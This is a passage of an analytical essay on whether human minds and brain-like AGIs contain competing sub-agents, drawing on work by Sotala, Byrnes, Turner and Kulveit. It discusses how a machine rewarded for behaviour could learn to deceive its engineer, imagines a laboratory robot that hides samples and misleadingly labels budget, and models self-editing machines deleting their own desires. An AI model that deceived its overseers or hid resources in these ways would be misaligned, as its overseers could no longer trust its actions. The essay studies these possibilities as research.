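Kaj Sotala has argued at length that human minds contain such parts. In *Sequence introduction*, which opened a series of essays in 2019, he calls the idea of a person as a single agent a leaky abstraction, a programmers' term for a simplification that usually works but sometimes fails because of the details it hides. Sotala thinks one has to look at the parts to predict the failures.

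*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, from the same series, describes several kinds of subagents. A default planning subagent looks for the best thing to do and does it. Others, called *protectors* in Internal Family Systems therapy, try to prevent past disasters from happening again and can overrule the planner. Sotala's example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was dangerous and developed a protector that agrees to every request. As an adult, Eric has no time left for himself, but saying no still feels unsafe, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises.

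Sotala counts habits as subagents too. Someone who checks their phone whenever they are bored may realise that they had better ideas when they let their mind wander, but keep checking the phone anyway. He explains this with a theory about the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum. According to the theory, many brain systems send the basal ganglia "bids" for or against particular actions, and the winning bid suppresses the others. The phone habit bids strongly because looking at the phone has often been rewarding. Bids that concern more important matters, such as immediate survival, get more weight, so the whole process roughly resembles a calculation of expected utility. Sotala describes *akrasia*, the philosophical term for acting against one's better judgement, as "subagent disagreement about what to do".

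The example in the essay that looks most like a contest between agents comes from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He was getting bored and sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagined that a competitor, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it. Anger kept him working for a while, although Challenger had never been interested in problems of that sort. Minsky interpreted this as his agency for Work exploiting Anger to stop Sleep. He argued that Work had to use a fantasy because a species that could simply switch off hunger or pain would soon die out.

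A single planner could do the same thing in Byrnes's design. In *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes says he can bring himself to tears, at least a little, by imagining kittens shivering in cold rain. He can't directly control the predictor that triggers crying, but it responds to what he imagines. Similarly, someone who is sleepy but wants to keep working can think of something that makes them angry. This doesn't require the anger or the sleepiness to have a strategy of its own.

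Sotala's later *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”* (2022) describes parts more cautiously, as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values rather than full subminds. These clusters become active at different times, according to innate and learned rules. The therapy literature includes a case in which a "confuser" part distracts a person from unpleasant thoughts. Sotala suspects that the person once happened to become confused while feeling uncomfortable, and that the brain learned to repeat the confusion because it brought relief. In Byrnes's design, an unpleasant thought might have a valence of −3 and a confused one a valence of 0. Moving from the first to the second produces a prediction error of +3, so whatever brought on the confusion becomes more valued, and nothing in the person need want to be confused for this to happen.

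Sotala still advises people to treat their parts as if they were real subminds, because he thinks this makes therapy more effective. That may be good advice, but it's weak evidence about how the mind works. His general definition of subagents also allows for passive ones, such as sets of beliefs that one system uses one at a time. This is close to Byrnes's picture of a single cortex that moves from thought to thought.

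### How rewards might build separate values

Shard theory reaches a similar view from reinforcement learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, credits the theory to Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who define *shards* as influences on decisions, built up by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. For example, when a friend's smile triggers an innate reward, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts form a friendship shard.

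Pope and Turner, like Byrnes, assume that the cortex starts out mostly random and learns from hardwired rewards. Their main example is a baby with an innate reward for tasting sugar while hungry. At first the baby learns only to reach for a juice pouch in front of her. Later she has a simple model of the room and knows that there is juice behind her. One day she happens to turn around, sees the pouch and drinks. The reward makes her more likely to turn around when she believes that there is juice behind her. After many such steps, she has a "juice shard", which is the collection of all the learned influences that steer her towards juice.

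Many other shards grow at the same time. The baby also learns to plan, because planning leads to rewards. A plan has to take several shards into account. Pope and Turner describe this as a kind of bidding, in which the juice shard bids for plans that her world model predicts will end in juice. If the winning plan changed every second, the baby would turn towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice, and get neither, so learning should discourage this switching.

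The theory predicts that a shard is most influential in situations like those that built it. Pope and Turner use this to explain why people who would ruin expensive shoes to save a drowning child in front of them rarely donate as much to save a child far away. Most of the rewards that taught them to care about children came from face-to-face encounters. Turner also finds that he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them. To show that the theory can't explain just anything, Pope and Turner invent the claim that tall sunflowers make people timid. The theory implies that this claim is false, because no plausible history of rewards would produce such a shard.

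All this is compatible with a single critic. Suppose Byrnes's roughly additive critic has learned a weight of 6 for "a child in danger" and −2 for "losing the price of a pair of shoes". The first concept is fully active when the child is in view, but let its activity be only 0.1 when someone reads a charity's leaflet. The valence guesses are

$$\text{at the pond: } 6 \times 1 - 2 = 4 \qquad\qquad \text{with the leaflet: } 6 \times 0.1 - 2 = -1.4$$

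so the person wades in but doesn't donate. A reader who commented on Pope and Turner's essay made a similar objection using AlphaGo, the Go program, which has a single neural network for estimating value. Such a network can also learn to respond differently in different contexts, and the reader asked what shard theory predicts that this simpler description does not. It is a good objection. Shards may be a helpful way to describe what one value function has learned, and in that case they are not an alternative to it.

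### The network with two destinations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and other researchers looked for context-dependent goals in a small artificial neural network. It had learned by reinforcement to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the same network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

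The researchers then tried to predict where the network would go. Guessing "cheese" every time was right in 71.4 per cent of cases, while a statistical formula that used three features of the maze was right in 82.4 per cent. One useful feature was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the network had to choose a route. This distance helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps to the cheese, which suggests that the network responded to how close the cheese looked. They concluded that the network had at least two goals and that context determined which one it pursued.

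This matters for counting agents because the network had only ever earned rewards for cheese, so a single drive had produced two goals. A brain-like AGI might likewise learn to pursue more things than it has innate drives.

But the result doesn't show that two goals require two evaluators. As an illustration, a single value function could give heading to the corner a constant score of 3 and heading to cheese at a straight-line distance of $d$ squares a score of $10 \times 0.8^d$. The cheese would score about 3.3 at five squares, which is above the corner's score, and about 2.6 at six, which is below it. The network would then go to nearby cheese and otherwise to the corner. The study's baseline was a guess that ignored the maze. The evidence would favour sub-agents only if a model with two goals made better predictions than a single value function that also takes distance into account.

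### Does it help to call the parts agents?

In *Hierarchical agency*, a dialogue with the AI model Claude, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit says that agents made of other agents are common and that the field needs a mathematical theory of them. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion, which is to treat a thing as having beliefs and goals whenever that helps to predict what it will do. By this standard, a company and its departments can both be agents. The larger agent doesn't have to be more powerful than its parts. Kulveit's example is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency but much less than its members.

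Kulveit applies the same idea to trained AI systems. During training, one part of an AI might come to track how helpful an answer is and another how harmless it is, so that the AI resembles a collection of "smaller AIs". How these parts interact could then determine how the whole develops, especially if the AI helps to prepare the data for its own further training. He sees human minds this way too. He says some people run an internal dictatorship that suppresses many of their motives, whereas he tries to make his own desires cooperate. He wants, but doesn't yet have, a theory that describes both levels with the same kind of mathematical object and can express ideas such as a whole being kind to its parts.

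A comment on the dialogue sketches a simple formal test, in which a choice is intended if some beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Either person's flip could be intended, because a fair coin is the best choice against an opponent who can detect and exploit any bias. It wins half the time, while a coin that favours heads 60 to 40 wins only 40 per cent of the time. Together, however, the two people produce each of the four possible combinations a quarter of the time. By this test each person is an agent but the pair is not, because no preferences over the combinations could make that even mix the single best choice. Its value is the average of the four combinations' values, which is never greater than the largest of them.

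Seth Herd, who also works on AI safety, replied to Kulveit that a collection of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind. He said the idea has been around since Minsky and is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. He thinks a mind can be described this way, but that the description isn't very useful. He expects the first AGIs to be agents built on large pretrained models, with components that differ in their abilities and tendencies but aren't much like agents themselves. Kulveit instead expects the first AGI to be a composite in much the same way as a human mind.

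Kulveit and Herd seem to agree that a description in terms of sub-agents should be judged by how useful it is, so evidence could settle their dispute. One could model the same system as several agents and as one evaluator, then see which model predicts it better. A single evaluator is an adequate model for Minsky's anger example and the maze network. Eric's protectors are harder to judge, because the same account could also describe one person who learned three ways to avoid getting into trouble.

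Usefulness is also a weak test, since people find it useful to say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. Byrnes uses a stricter one, which separates things that have explicit goals for the future from things that only serve somebody's goals. He wants his children to have a good life, for example, whereas a sandwich is supposed to be tasty and nourishing but has no goals. The phone habit has no explicit goals either, because it triggers an action when the person is bored without representing a future in which they are looking at a phone.

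### Three sets of plates

Sotala's strongest evidence is that people are often inconsistent, and some of this inconsistency looks like the work of several agents with different preferences. Byrnes explains it by saying that the brain evaluates thoughts rather than outcomes. His example is a prize for which the winner can choose one of three sets of plates:

- A: five lovely plates
- B: five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
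- C: five plates that are just OK

Byrnes thinks some people would prefer B to A, because B is A with extra plates. They would prefer C to B, because the plates in C are nicer on average, and A to C for the same reason. Their preferences would be circular. As far as he knows, nobody has run this exact experiment, and he bases the guess on a similar case in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

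To see how one critic could produce the circle, give a lovely plate a quality of 10, an OK plate 6 and an ugly plate 1. The average quality is 10 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. If each comparison draws attention to a single feature, and the critic scores the thought on that feature, the choices are as follows:

| Choice | What stands out | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Number of plates | 5 and 15 | B |
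| B or C | Average quality | 4 and 6 | C |
| C or A | Average quality | 6 and 10 | A |

Someone who owns C and pays a coin for each swap will trade C for A, A for B, and then B for C, ending up with the original plates and three fewer coins. The critic doesn't change during these trades. If it used fixed weights for number and quality in every comparison, the cycle would disappear, whatever the weights were.

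By the test with the coins, the owner is not an agent, because no set of preferences over the plates could make all three choices best. But "more plates" and "nicer plates" would each count as an agent, because each gives a consistent ranking of the three sets. That seems wrong, since neither plans anything. Something can therefore have consistent preferences without being an agent, and a system with inconsistent preferences need not contain several agents.

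One of Byrnes's readers objected that choosing C over B makes no sense, since B includes five lovely plates. Byrnes asked the reader to imagine fifteen plates of the same design, ten of them cracked or chipped, all mixed together. Many people would see one set that nobody could safely eat off. With some effort, a person might think of keeping the five good plates and throwing the rest away, and would then see that B is at least as good as A and better than C. One new thought can therefore remove the circular preference, without any negotiation between a part that likes quantity and a part that likes quality.

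### Why noticed cycles tend to disappear

The plates example shows why a reflective machine should often find it easy to fix the circular preferences it notices, as Byrnes expects. The thought "stop paying to go in circles" is attractive whether the machine is considering the number of plates or their quality, so it can act on that thought without overriding either preference.

Human behaviour gives some support for this. Sotala points out that in experiments on framing, the effect of wording on choice, different groups often see different versions of a question. The effect is weaker when the same people see both versions, because many of them realise that different answers would be inconsistent.

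Machines that give up their circular preferences may still disagree about which plates to keep. One that settles on average quality will rank A first and B last, while one that settles on number will rank B first, and neither ranking is circular. If a machine doesn't think of throwing away the ugly plates, its ranking may depend on which feature it was thinking about when it noticed the problem. Two copies of one machine could therefore become equally consistent but want different things.

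Noticing can also fail for reasons that more intelligence won't entirely remove. Byrnes suspects that there are only so many efficient ways to search a large world model. He expects brain-like AGIs to have some systematic reasoning errors that programmers cannot fix in the code. The AGIs would have to learn to correct for them, much as people do by reading books about bias.

Sotala thinks a theory of subagents is best at explaining inconsistencies that survive even after a person has noticed them. The person with the phone knows about the habit and dislikes it. But the phone differs from the plates, because checking it does bring a reward. Sotala lists several reasons why such habits last. People know the benefits of the old behaviour from direct experience, but may have learned about those of the new one from a less trusted source, such as a scientific study. Distant rewards may never arrive.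 And looking at the phone is usually worse than daydreaming but sometimes much better. All of these factors would also affect a single critic that learns mainly from first-hand experience, so both theories predict persistent bad habits.

### What would reveal a true sub-agent?

A more telling sign would be behaviour that serves one goal by working against another, and that adapts when the other goal gets in the way. Suppose a laboratory robot has learned to value both finished experiments and a tidy room. If it keeps old samples while thinking about experiments and throws them out while cleaning, it is only switching by context. But suppose that, while working on experiments, it starts hiding samples in places it doesn't usually clean, and finds a new hiding place after a cleaning session uncovers one. It also sets aside some of the budget under a misleading label to replace the samples it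 loses. The robot then has plans and resources devoted to finishing experiments, and it uses them against its own tidying much as it would against an opponent.

A single act of this kind would not be enough. Byrnes's wavering smoker may throw away a full packet of cigarettes while thinking about being healthy, but a single planner who knows the craving will return can do the same. People often plan against their own future wishes, partly because they care how they look to others.

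The difference between the robot and the smoker is probably memory. If the robot remembers during cleaning where it hid the samples, hiding them achieves very little. It will also notice that it is wasting time on both tasks, and its habit of removing such conflicts should eventually lead it to stop, perhaps by giving the samples their own shelf. A rival sub-agent can last only if some information is available when one goal is active but not when the other is. Such a rival could form even with a single critic, because the critic evaluates only the current thought. If no thought ever contains both the hiding and the searching, the critic cannot learn that together they are a waste.

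Sotala's work gives a reason to think that human memory can divide in this way. He suggests that a learned pattern may store a partial snapshot of the brain's state at the time, so that a reaction learned at age six brings back other feelings and thoughts from that age. In *Sequence introduction*, he traces subagents to networks of memories that have not become integrated with one another. He describes a range of severity, from everyday procrastination to dissociative identity disorder (formerly called multiple personality disorder). If he is right, most people are far from having full sub-agents, but the same process could produce them in extreme cases.

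Researchers could test for this directly in a machine. They could teach it a fact while one goal is active, then check whether it can use the fact while pursuing a competing goal. They could also block its usual route to one goal and see whether it prepares another route in advance, to the detriment of everything else it values. The existing experiments could not have detected a rival of this kind. The maze network and the hungry, thirsty mice both switched between goals, but neither had anything to hide or any way to make the other choice unavailable later.

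## Why do people struggle against themselves?

People often feel that one part of them is working against another. Byrnes's main example is someone on hunger strike for freedom, who wants both to eat and to hold out. The striker might promise in public to continue, ask friends to keep food out of sight, or think of past heroes when the hunger gets bad. All these plans serve the wish for freedom. Hardly anyone plans a day ahead to weaken their own resolve so that they will eat. Hunger and sleepiness can also conflict, but neither leads people to plan against the other.

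In Byrnes's design, one valence signal settles both conflicts, and both of the striker's wishes ultimately come from innate drives. Byrnes therefore has to explain how an innate drive could make anyone care about freedom, why only the wish for freedom leads to elaborate planning, and why that wish feels like "me" while the hunger feels like an intrusion.

### Is the cortex at war with the brainstem?

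A popular answer is that two parts of the brain compete for control. Jeff Hawkins, who studies the brain partly to build AI, distinguishes an "old brain", which produces emotions and basic behaviours, from the neocortex. He told the interviewer Guy Kawasaki that the neocortex fills about 70 per cent of the brain and is the reason people are intelligent. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins writes that the old brain can take control and make people do things they know they shouldn't. He says it usually wins: "We eat the cake." In the book's foreword, Richard Dawkins gives an example much like the hunger strike, in which a prisoner under torture feels an urge from the old brain to end the pain whatever the consequences, while loyalty to country and comrades comes from the neocortex.

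This answer is plausible for two reasons. Only the cortex has a detailed model of the world, so we would expect it to do the planning. And natural selection shaped the older regions when sugar was scarce, which would explain why medical advice does little to weaken the urge for cake.

Byrnes's main objection is that the answer leaves the striker's values unexplained. He asks why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If the reply is that freedom leads to dignity, one can ask why the striker cares about dignity, and eventually the answer has to be that something just feels good or bad. A cortex that only learned to predict its senses could discover that hunger strikes sometimes free prisoners, but that would not make it want prisoners to be free. Byrnes relies here on Hume's law, the principle that facts alone never imply what one ought to do,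 and he grants that not everyone accepts it.

Byrnes also has evidence from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression. They have been just as successful at finding groups that control parenting and sociability. If people are similar, as he expects, then kindness has the same sort of origin as rage. But the human hypothalamus is very hard to study at this scale, so the evidence for people is indirect.

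The objection shows that the wish for freedom needs an innate source, but it doesn't show that the source is in the brainstem or hypothalamus. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that a drive such as curiosity might arise from how the cortex is organised. Even so, Hawkins's division doesn't fit the hunger strike. A striker who gives in has to know how to find and get food, so the wish to eat uses the cortex too. And if Byrnes is right, the wish for freedom uses the hypothalamus.

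Byrnes does think the anatomical answer has some truth to it, because the desires people endorse and the urges they disown tend to come from different parts of the reward function. He traces most endorsed desires to a single innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward.

### How wanting something can be rewarding

Byrnes explains this drive in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). The drive is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If I am talking to Zoe and she seems pleased, my brain produces a reward, and if she seems displeased, it produces a punishment, so I come to want Zoe to like me and what I am doing. The effect is greater if Zoe is a friend or someone I admire.

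The same circuits also respond, more faintly, when I only imagine Zoe's reaction. In Byrnes's design, this happens because the Steering Subsystem receives forecasts about the current thought, and imagining a pleased Zoe produces some of the same forecasts as seeing her pleased. Because this faint reward is always available, seeking it can become a habit. Byrnes guesses that some people turn their attention to how they look to others 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he thinks pride often consists of this.

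Approval has most influence over *self-reflective* thoughts, which are thoughts about oneself. The thought "myself smoking a cigarette" is close to a picture of how one would look to somebody else, so imagined approval or disapproval affects its valence much more than it affects the valence of "a cigarette". People can also picture themselves wanting things. The striker's friends can't see whether the striker still wants to be free, but the striker's own reward function receives information about the striker's thoughts, so it can reward or punish the wanting itself.

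Most reward functions in AI research are instead *behaviourist*, which means roughly that they depend on what a system does and not on what it is thinking. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn something like a desire to be noticed following the rules, rather than pride in being honest. That desire is compatible with deceiving the engineer.

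Without Approval Reward, wanting something normally seems good only because it helps one get the thing. Let $V(X)$ be the value of getting $X$, and let $p$ be the amount by which wanting $X$ raises the chance of getting it. As a rough model, the value of *wanting* $X$ is then

$$W(X) = p\,V(X)$$

Since $p$ is positive, a machine that likes $X$ will also like wanting $X$. Its wants about its wants only echo the wants themselves, apart from any cost that one desire imposes on another. Approval Reward adds a term for how admirable the wanting seems:

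$$W(X) = p\,V(X) + A(X)$$

Byrnes observes that people often want sweets but don't want to want them, and dislike homework but wish they liked it. With $p = 0.5$ and some invented values, the second formula produces both attitudes:

| | Value of the thing | Value of wanting it, without approval | Approval | Value of wanting it, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets | 4 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Homework | −2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

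The approval term also depends on the people around a person. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If this person's friends admire walkers and find readers embarrassing, the person will probably say, "I skipped my walk because I'm addicted to this dumb book." Among people who admire the well-read, the same person would blame restlessness for not reading. Walking is the desire in the first case and the urge in the second, and reading is the reverse. The person's brain has the same parts in both cases, so the switch is hard to explain if desires come from the cortex and urges from the brainstem.

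This also suggests how the striker can value freedom without an innate drive that represents it. The striker learned the concept, learned that admired people suffered for it, and now finds it rewarding to be someone who does the same.

### Why only one side makes elaborate plans

In this design, any goal with positive valence leads to some planning. Someone lying in bed with a train to catch will think of ways to get up, but also of reasons why five more minutes can't hurt. The two goals become unequal when a plan has to take the planner's own mind into account.

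Byrnes's example in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024) is a smoker trying to quit. An elaborate plan for getting a cigarette might go like this: "My promise to quit is in the way, so I'll drive to Jo's house, where the smell of smoke will help me overcome it." The smoker can't think this through without thinking "myself smoking", and that thought has negative valence, so the plan seems bad and the smoker may stop planning. Planning to stay off cigarettes also involves thoughts about oneself, but these are pleasant, so it can go on for days. Similarly, the striker can plan how to resist hunger tomorrow but can't comfortably plan how to break tomorrow's resolve.

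Simple plans can escape this check. In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self* (2024), Byrnes describes a smoker who sees a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag, takes everything out, gets the cigarette and puts everything back. This takes skill and several steps, but it happens too quickly for him to think of himself as a smoker.

Addiction is a harder case because some heavy drinkers hide bottles in advance and invent cover stories, which takes a lot of thought about themselves and other people. Byrnes could reply that at those moments the drinker wants to drink and finds "myself drinking" attractive. He says that someone inventing excuses to stay in bed evidently wants to stay there, at least for the moment. But unless researchers can measure the valence of the self-reflective thought separately, this reply would protect his rule from almost any counterexample.

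### What willpower does

Philosophers have long asked how people can resist a desire when it is strongest, if they always do what they most want. *How Is Willpower Possible?* discusses two answers. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith treat self-control as a passive tendency to have thoughts that change one's desires. Alfred Mele treats it as something a person does while also acting on the unwanted desire. The paper argues that neither answer accounts for a full exertion of will, and proposes instead that the mind is divided.

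Byrnes explains willpower without dividing the mind. He thinks it consists of deliberately keeping a self-reflective thought, such as "myself getting out of bed", at the centre of attention so that the feeling of the pillow can't replace it. He proposes that an innate drive makes deliberate attention unpleasant, because concentration keeps out random thoughts, which are sometimes useful. Suppose the thought of getting up has a value of 3. If the unpleasantness of holding it firmly subtracts 2, the total is 1 and the person gets up. On a day when concentrating is harder and subtracts 4, the total is −1 and another thought replaces it. If the person holds the thought only loosely, the feeling of the pillow may replace it.

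On this account, a person's strongest desire depends on what they are thinking about, as it did for the wavering smoker. This resolves much of the philosophical puzzle, but something still has to bring the thought of getting up to mind, which Byrnes attributes to association and learned habits. As far as he knows, nobody has tested whether the drive against deliberate attention exists.

Byrnes thinks the sense of an outside force comes from the brain's learned model of itself. Most people's models include what he calls the *Active Self*, an inner source of wanting and deciding. When people notice sustained planning towards a goal, they conclude that the Active Self wants it. Sustained planning usually requires pleasant self-reflective thoughts, so the wish for freedom seems to belong to the self. Hunger interferes with those plans, so it seems to come from outside, much as people call an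 addiction a monkey on their back. But Byrnes thinks the Active Self is only a concept the cortex has learned, like "lithium-ion battery", and doesn't correspond to a part of the brain that could fight the other parts.

### The same design without the struggle

If this is right, whether a machine struggles against its own desires depends on its reward function, even if the rest of its design stays the same. Suppose two laboratory robots have identical critics. Both get rewards for finishing experiments and charging their batteries, and have learned to stay at the charger longer than they need to. The first has no other drives. It may hesitate between the charger and the bench, but it has no reason to be ashamed of liking the charger. The second also has an Approval Reward and has learned to admire hard-working engineers. It finds the thought "myself lounging at the charger" unpleasant, so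 it asks a technician to move the charger to another floor, but an hour later, when it is thinking only about its battery, it wishes the charger were back.

Each robot makes all its decisions with one value function. The second robot comes closer to failing the test of agreement about self-change, because it makes arrangements in one state that it would undo in another. If it could also edit its own drives, it might make much bigger changes than moving the charger. Byrnes expects reflection to change a machine with Approval Reward at least as much as it changes people, whereas a machine without it should mainly get better at pursuing the desires it already has.

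He thinks the first robot is the more likely kind, because programmers would have to add Approval Reward on purpose and nobody yet knows how. He says language models do show some of its effects, because they learned from human writing, but he takes no position on whether those effects will last as the models become more powerful.

One reader suggested that a machine could acquire something similar without a special drive, since doing what one's community approves of is a sensible rule in an unpredictable world. Byrnes replied that a clever agent learns when to break such rules. He used to wear boots whenever it snowed, but now that he knows why they help, he sometimes leaves them at home. A machine that sought approval only because it was useful would likewise stop when approval was no longer useful. He thinks people are different because their concern for approval appears early in life and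 persists even when it no longer benefits them.

### People with weak social motives

If Approval Reward causes most inner struggle, people who have little of it should struggle less. Byrnes thinks this describes one kind of sociopath. In his theory, these people have unusually low physiological arousal, which weakens the rewards of approval and sympathy but leaves hunger and most other drives at normal strength.

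Some observations about sociopaths fit Byrnes's model. The psychologist Martha Stout has described appeals for pity as a telltale sign of sociopathy. Byrnes thinks sociopaths make these appeals because they work well and because sociopaths don't feel the discomfort that deters other people. He also says that at least some sociopaths seem to lack a firm sense of who they are, as one might expect if their thoughts about themselves bring little reward or punishment. But when a reader first asked him what sociopaths want to want, he said he didn't know. In May 2026 he added that the evidence made sense in his model after all. Because this explanation came after the evidence, it supports the model less than a successful prediction would have.

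Byrnes claims that people usually take the first step of a long plan because it makes them proud straight away, so people who feel little pride should find such plans harder to start. Sociopaths' reputation for impulsiveness isn't clear evidence for this, because Byrnes attributes their impulsiveness to low arousal, which causes boredom and thrill-seeking. He adds that some sociopaths carry out elaborate plans very successfully. This is consistent with his theory, because without Approval Reward the thought of oneself pursuing a goal simply takes on the value of the goal.

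A better test would look at how people with weak social motives deal with their own temptations. A smoker who doesn't care what anyone thinks may still fear lung disease, and might throw the cigarettes away for that reason alone. If they bind themselves in this way as often as everyone else, Approval Reward is not the main source of self-control. The test would have to measure each social motive separately, since they don't always go together. One of Byrnes's readers reported feeling almost no guilt or concern for others but being extremely sensitive to what people thought of her.

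### Rival explanations

Another tradition explains moral motivation by a dedicated system for norms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes this system as a set of psychological mechanisms for picking up local rules, following them and punishing people who break them. Byrnes tries to explain all three with Approval Reward. A reader pointed out that punishment is the weak point, because punishing a liar makes someone look honest only if people already see punishment as a sign of caring about honesty. Byrnes answered that people first get angry for other reasons, such as missing out on pizza because their sister loves sushi. Observers learn from this that anger shows what someone values, so anger at liars can then earn approval. The reader found this plausible but incomplete.

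Either theory could explain the hunger strike with a single final verdict, but they differ about which rules people internalise. A norm system would pick up the rules that are common around a person, while Approval Reward would favour the rules of people they admire. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

Other explanations of self-control do not rely on approval. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, for example, describes it as bargaining between a person's present and future selves. A reader who cited Ainslie's work added that appetites grow stronger when there is a chance to satisfy them. This would help explain why a hunger striker wavers when a tray of food arrives. It also fits Byrnes's design, because the sight of food changes which thoughts come up.

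The most serious criticism in the comments on Byrnes's essay is that Approval Reward can explain too much. Byrnes uses it to explain why someone saves for three months to buy a car. He says the saver feels proud now and probably tells friends about the plan. The critic thought other motives explained this better and couldn't see what the theory predicts that its rivals don't. The problem gets worse when nobody around the saver approves, because Byrnes can say the saver is imagining an admirer. He says much the same about rebels, who he thinks are almost always following another group's norms. Testing the theory would require finding out whom a person admires before looking at which desires that person disowns.

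Byrnes is still changing this part of his account. He no longer thinks that people disown their urges through wishful thinking about themselves. In October 2025 he said his view of the difference between endorsed and disowned desires had changed somewhat, and he rewrote the relevant passage of his introductory series in January 2026 and again in June.

Readers also asked whether an agent could cheat its own Approval Reward. One argued that people mostly can't, because they can't edit their minds, but that an AGI might. Another reported partly doing it by replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character they chose. This reader, who had been "pathologically selfless", began to feel proud of selfish acts and almost stopped reacting to the deaths of loved ones. The reader called the result a mess, with much of the old morality remaining alongside the new motives.

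## Would a system that can edit itself erase one of its own desires?

A machine without Approval Reward has no reason to be ashamed of any of its desires, but two of them can still conflict. Suppose it wants to design better solar cells and to keep a large garden. If it could rewrite itself, it could do better at either goal by removing its desire for the other.

Byrnes tentatively thinks that a system that can edit itself is unlikely to erase one desire in favor of another, an outcome he calls "total victory" in a footnote to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. He expects the system to keep both desires and split its time and resources between them, much as an agent with logarithmic returns would. He calls such an agent reflectively stable, meaning that it would leave its goals alone even if it thought carefully about changing them.

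### Judging the edit by present standards

The machine has to decide on the edit before making it, so it uses the desires it has now, including the one it might delete. Let $x$ and $y$ be the shares of a year's effort that go to solar cells and the garden, with $x + y = 1$, and let the machine value a year at

$$\ln(1 + 10x) + \ln(1 + 10y)$$

An even split scores $2\ln 6$, or about 3.58. If the machine deletes its desire for the garden, it will spend the whole year on solar cells, which scores $\ln 11$, or about 2.40. The edited machine would be perfectly happy with that year, but the machine that makes the decision would not. (With plain logarithms, having no garden at all would be infinitely bad, and nothing could justify the edit. Adding 1 makes the loss finite.)

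Deleting a desire also gives the machine no new options. A machine that wants both things can still spend the whole year on solar cells if that is the best plan. So the edit can only pay if the desire does some damage beyond its fair claim on the machine's time. For example, the machine might keep dropping one job halfway through to start the other. If inner conflict wastes a share $w$ of its effort and it splits the rest evenly, the year is worth

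$$2\ln\bigl(1 + 5(1 - w)\bigr)$$

which falls below 2.40 only when $w$ is more than about 54 per cent. The same figure applies to a blackmailer who knows that the machine loves its garden and demands some of its effort in return for not burning it down. Even then, deletion would have to beat cheaper remedies, such as gardening only on Sundays or hiring a guard.

The threshold rises as the machine becomes more capable, because more solar cells add little to an already enormous number of them. With ten times as much effort to spend, the machine would have to waste about 82 per cent of it before deleting the desire became worthwhile. With a tenth as much effort, the threshold would be 17 per cent.

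### Desires that rarely get a turn

So far the two desires have been equally strong. If the garden term has a weight $b$ below 1, the machine spends less time gardening and has less to lose from the edit:

| Weight of the garden | Share of effort it gets | Waste that would justify deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | more than 54% |
| 0.5 | 30% | more than 27% |
| 0.2 | 10% | more than 4% |
| 0.05 | none | any |

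Diminishing returns therefore give weak desires much less protection than strong ones. If the desire to garden has a weight below one eleventh, the first hour in the garden is worth less than the last hour on solar cells, so the machine never gardens.

Without diminishing returns, the stronger desire takes all the time, as eating did when it competed with status for ten hours. A machine that values a year at $x + 0.9y$ would therefore spend no time on the garden. It would lose nothing by deleting its desire for the garden, and if keeping that desire caused even slight waste, it would have a reason to delete it.

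Uncertainty about the future is a reason to delay erasing a desire. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that new tools will double what a year of gardening achieves. A machine that still wanted the garden would switch to it and score 1.8, whereas the edited machine would carry on with solar cells and score 1. By present standards, keeping the desire has an expected value of $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1.8 = 1.04$, so it is worth keeping if it wastes less than about 4 per cent of the machine's effort.

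### Do learned values level off when rewards do?

Byrnes's argument needs diminishing returns in the values that the critic has learned, and these may not have the same shape as the rewards.

Suppose the fixed rewards for a day's work are $\ln(1+10x)$ for solar cells and $0.9\ln(1+10y)$ for the garden, where $x$ and $y$ are now shares of a day. During training, other duties took up most of the machine's time, so it never spent more than a tenth of a day on either. At a tenth of a day, the average reward was 6.93 points per day for solar cells and 6.24 for the garden. If the critic simply extends these rates, it values a day at $6.93x + 6.24y$, which is the linear case multiplied by 6.93. The machine concludes that it should never garden and that it can safely delete the desire to garden.

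The machine would be wrong by the standard of its own rewards. A whole day on solar cells would bring a reward of 2.40 rather than the 6.93 it expects, and an even split would bring about 3.40. Trying both plans for a few days could correct the critic, but a machine that deleted the desire first might never try the even split.

The critic can also make the opposite mistake. Under Byrnes's roughly additive rule, the concept "plenty of solar cells" may be fully active whether a plan would produce a thousand cells or a million. If the weights are 3 for plenty of solar cells and 2 for a fine garden, a plan for a million cells and no garden scores 3, and a plan for a thousand cells and a garden scores 5. The machine keeps its garden, but only because the extra cells add nothing to the score.

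So we can't tell from the reward function alone whether a desire is safe. Byrnes's prediction is plausible for drives that wear off quickly, such as hunger, if the machine has often experienced them wearing off. It is less plausible for open-ended goals on a scale the machine has never encountered.

### When each part judges only for itself

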